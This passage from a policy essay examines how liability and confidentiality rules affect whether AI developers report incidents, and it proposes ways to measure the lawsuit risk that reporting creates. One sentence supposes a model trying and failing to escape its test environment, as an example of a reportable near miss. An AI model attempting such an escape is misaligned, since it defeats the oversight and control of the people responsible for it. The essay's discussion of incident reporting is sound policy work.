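Lawmakers could fix that by requiring the developer to send a brief notice, without the analysis, to anyone its model had harmed. Notice would raise the chance of a suit, perhaps well above the 20% at which reporting is in the developer's interest. No rule can keep victims fully informed without making them more likely to sue. If notice were required, the developer would report only if the penalty for concealment were large or someone else paid part of the damages.

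This conflict does not arise for near misses. If a model tried to escape its test environment and failed, nobody has a claim to lose, so a regulator could protect the whole report. Such reports would still be useful, as they are in aviation, where most of what pilots report to NASA concerns errors that did no harm.

### Measuring the risk

The 10% and 60% in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures for AI. Researchers could compare incidents that developers reported to the states with similar ones that came to light in other ways, counting how many of each led to a lawsuit within three years. If reported incidents led to suits only a few percentage points more often, developers would have little reason to keep quiet for fear of private damages, and regulators could concentrate on penalties. If the gap were 50 points, as in the example, forgiving penalties alone would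 achieve almost nothing for incidents with victims.

With so few developers, this would take years. Antitrust researchers could get a faster but rougher answer by comparing the damages paid by cartel members that confessed with those paid by similar companies that the authorities caught without a confession.

Researchers could survey developers' in-house lawyers, who would advise on whether to report an incident. Each lawyer would read about several invented incidents, with random variation in whether a court could see the report, whether the law capped damages, and how large the penalty for concealment was. The lawyers would say anonymously whether they would advise reporting. If protecting the report increased the share who advised reporting by as much as capping damages did, legislators could encourage reporting without limiting victims' compensation.

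A court may settle part of this question before lawmakers do. A plaintiff will eventually ask a judge to order a developer to produce an incident report that it filed with California or New York. If the judge agrees, developers will know that the state's promise of confidentiality does not apply in lawsuits, and lawmakers will have to decide whether to extend it.
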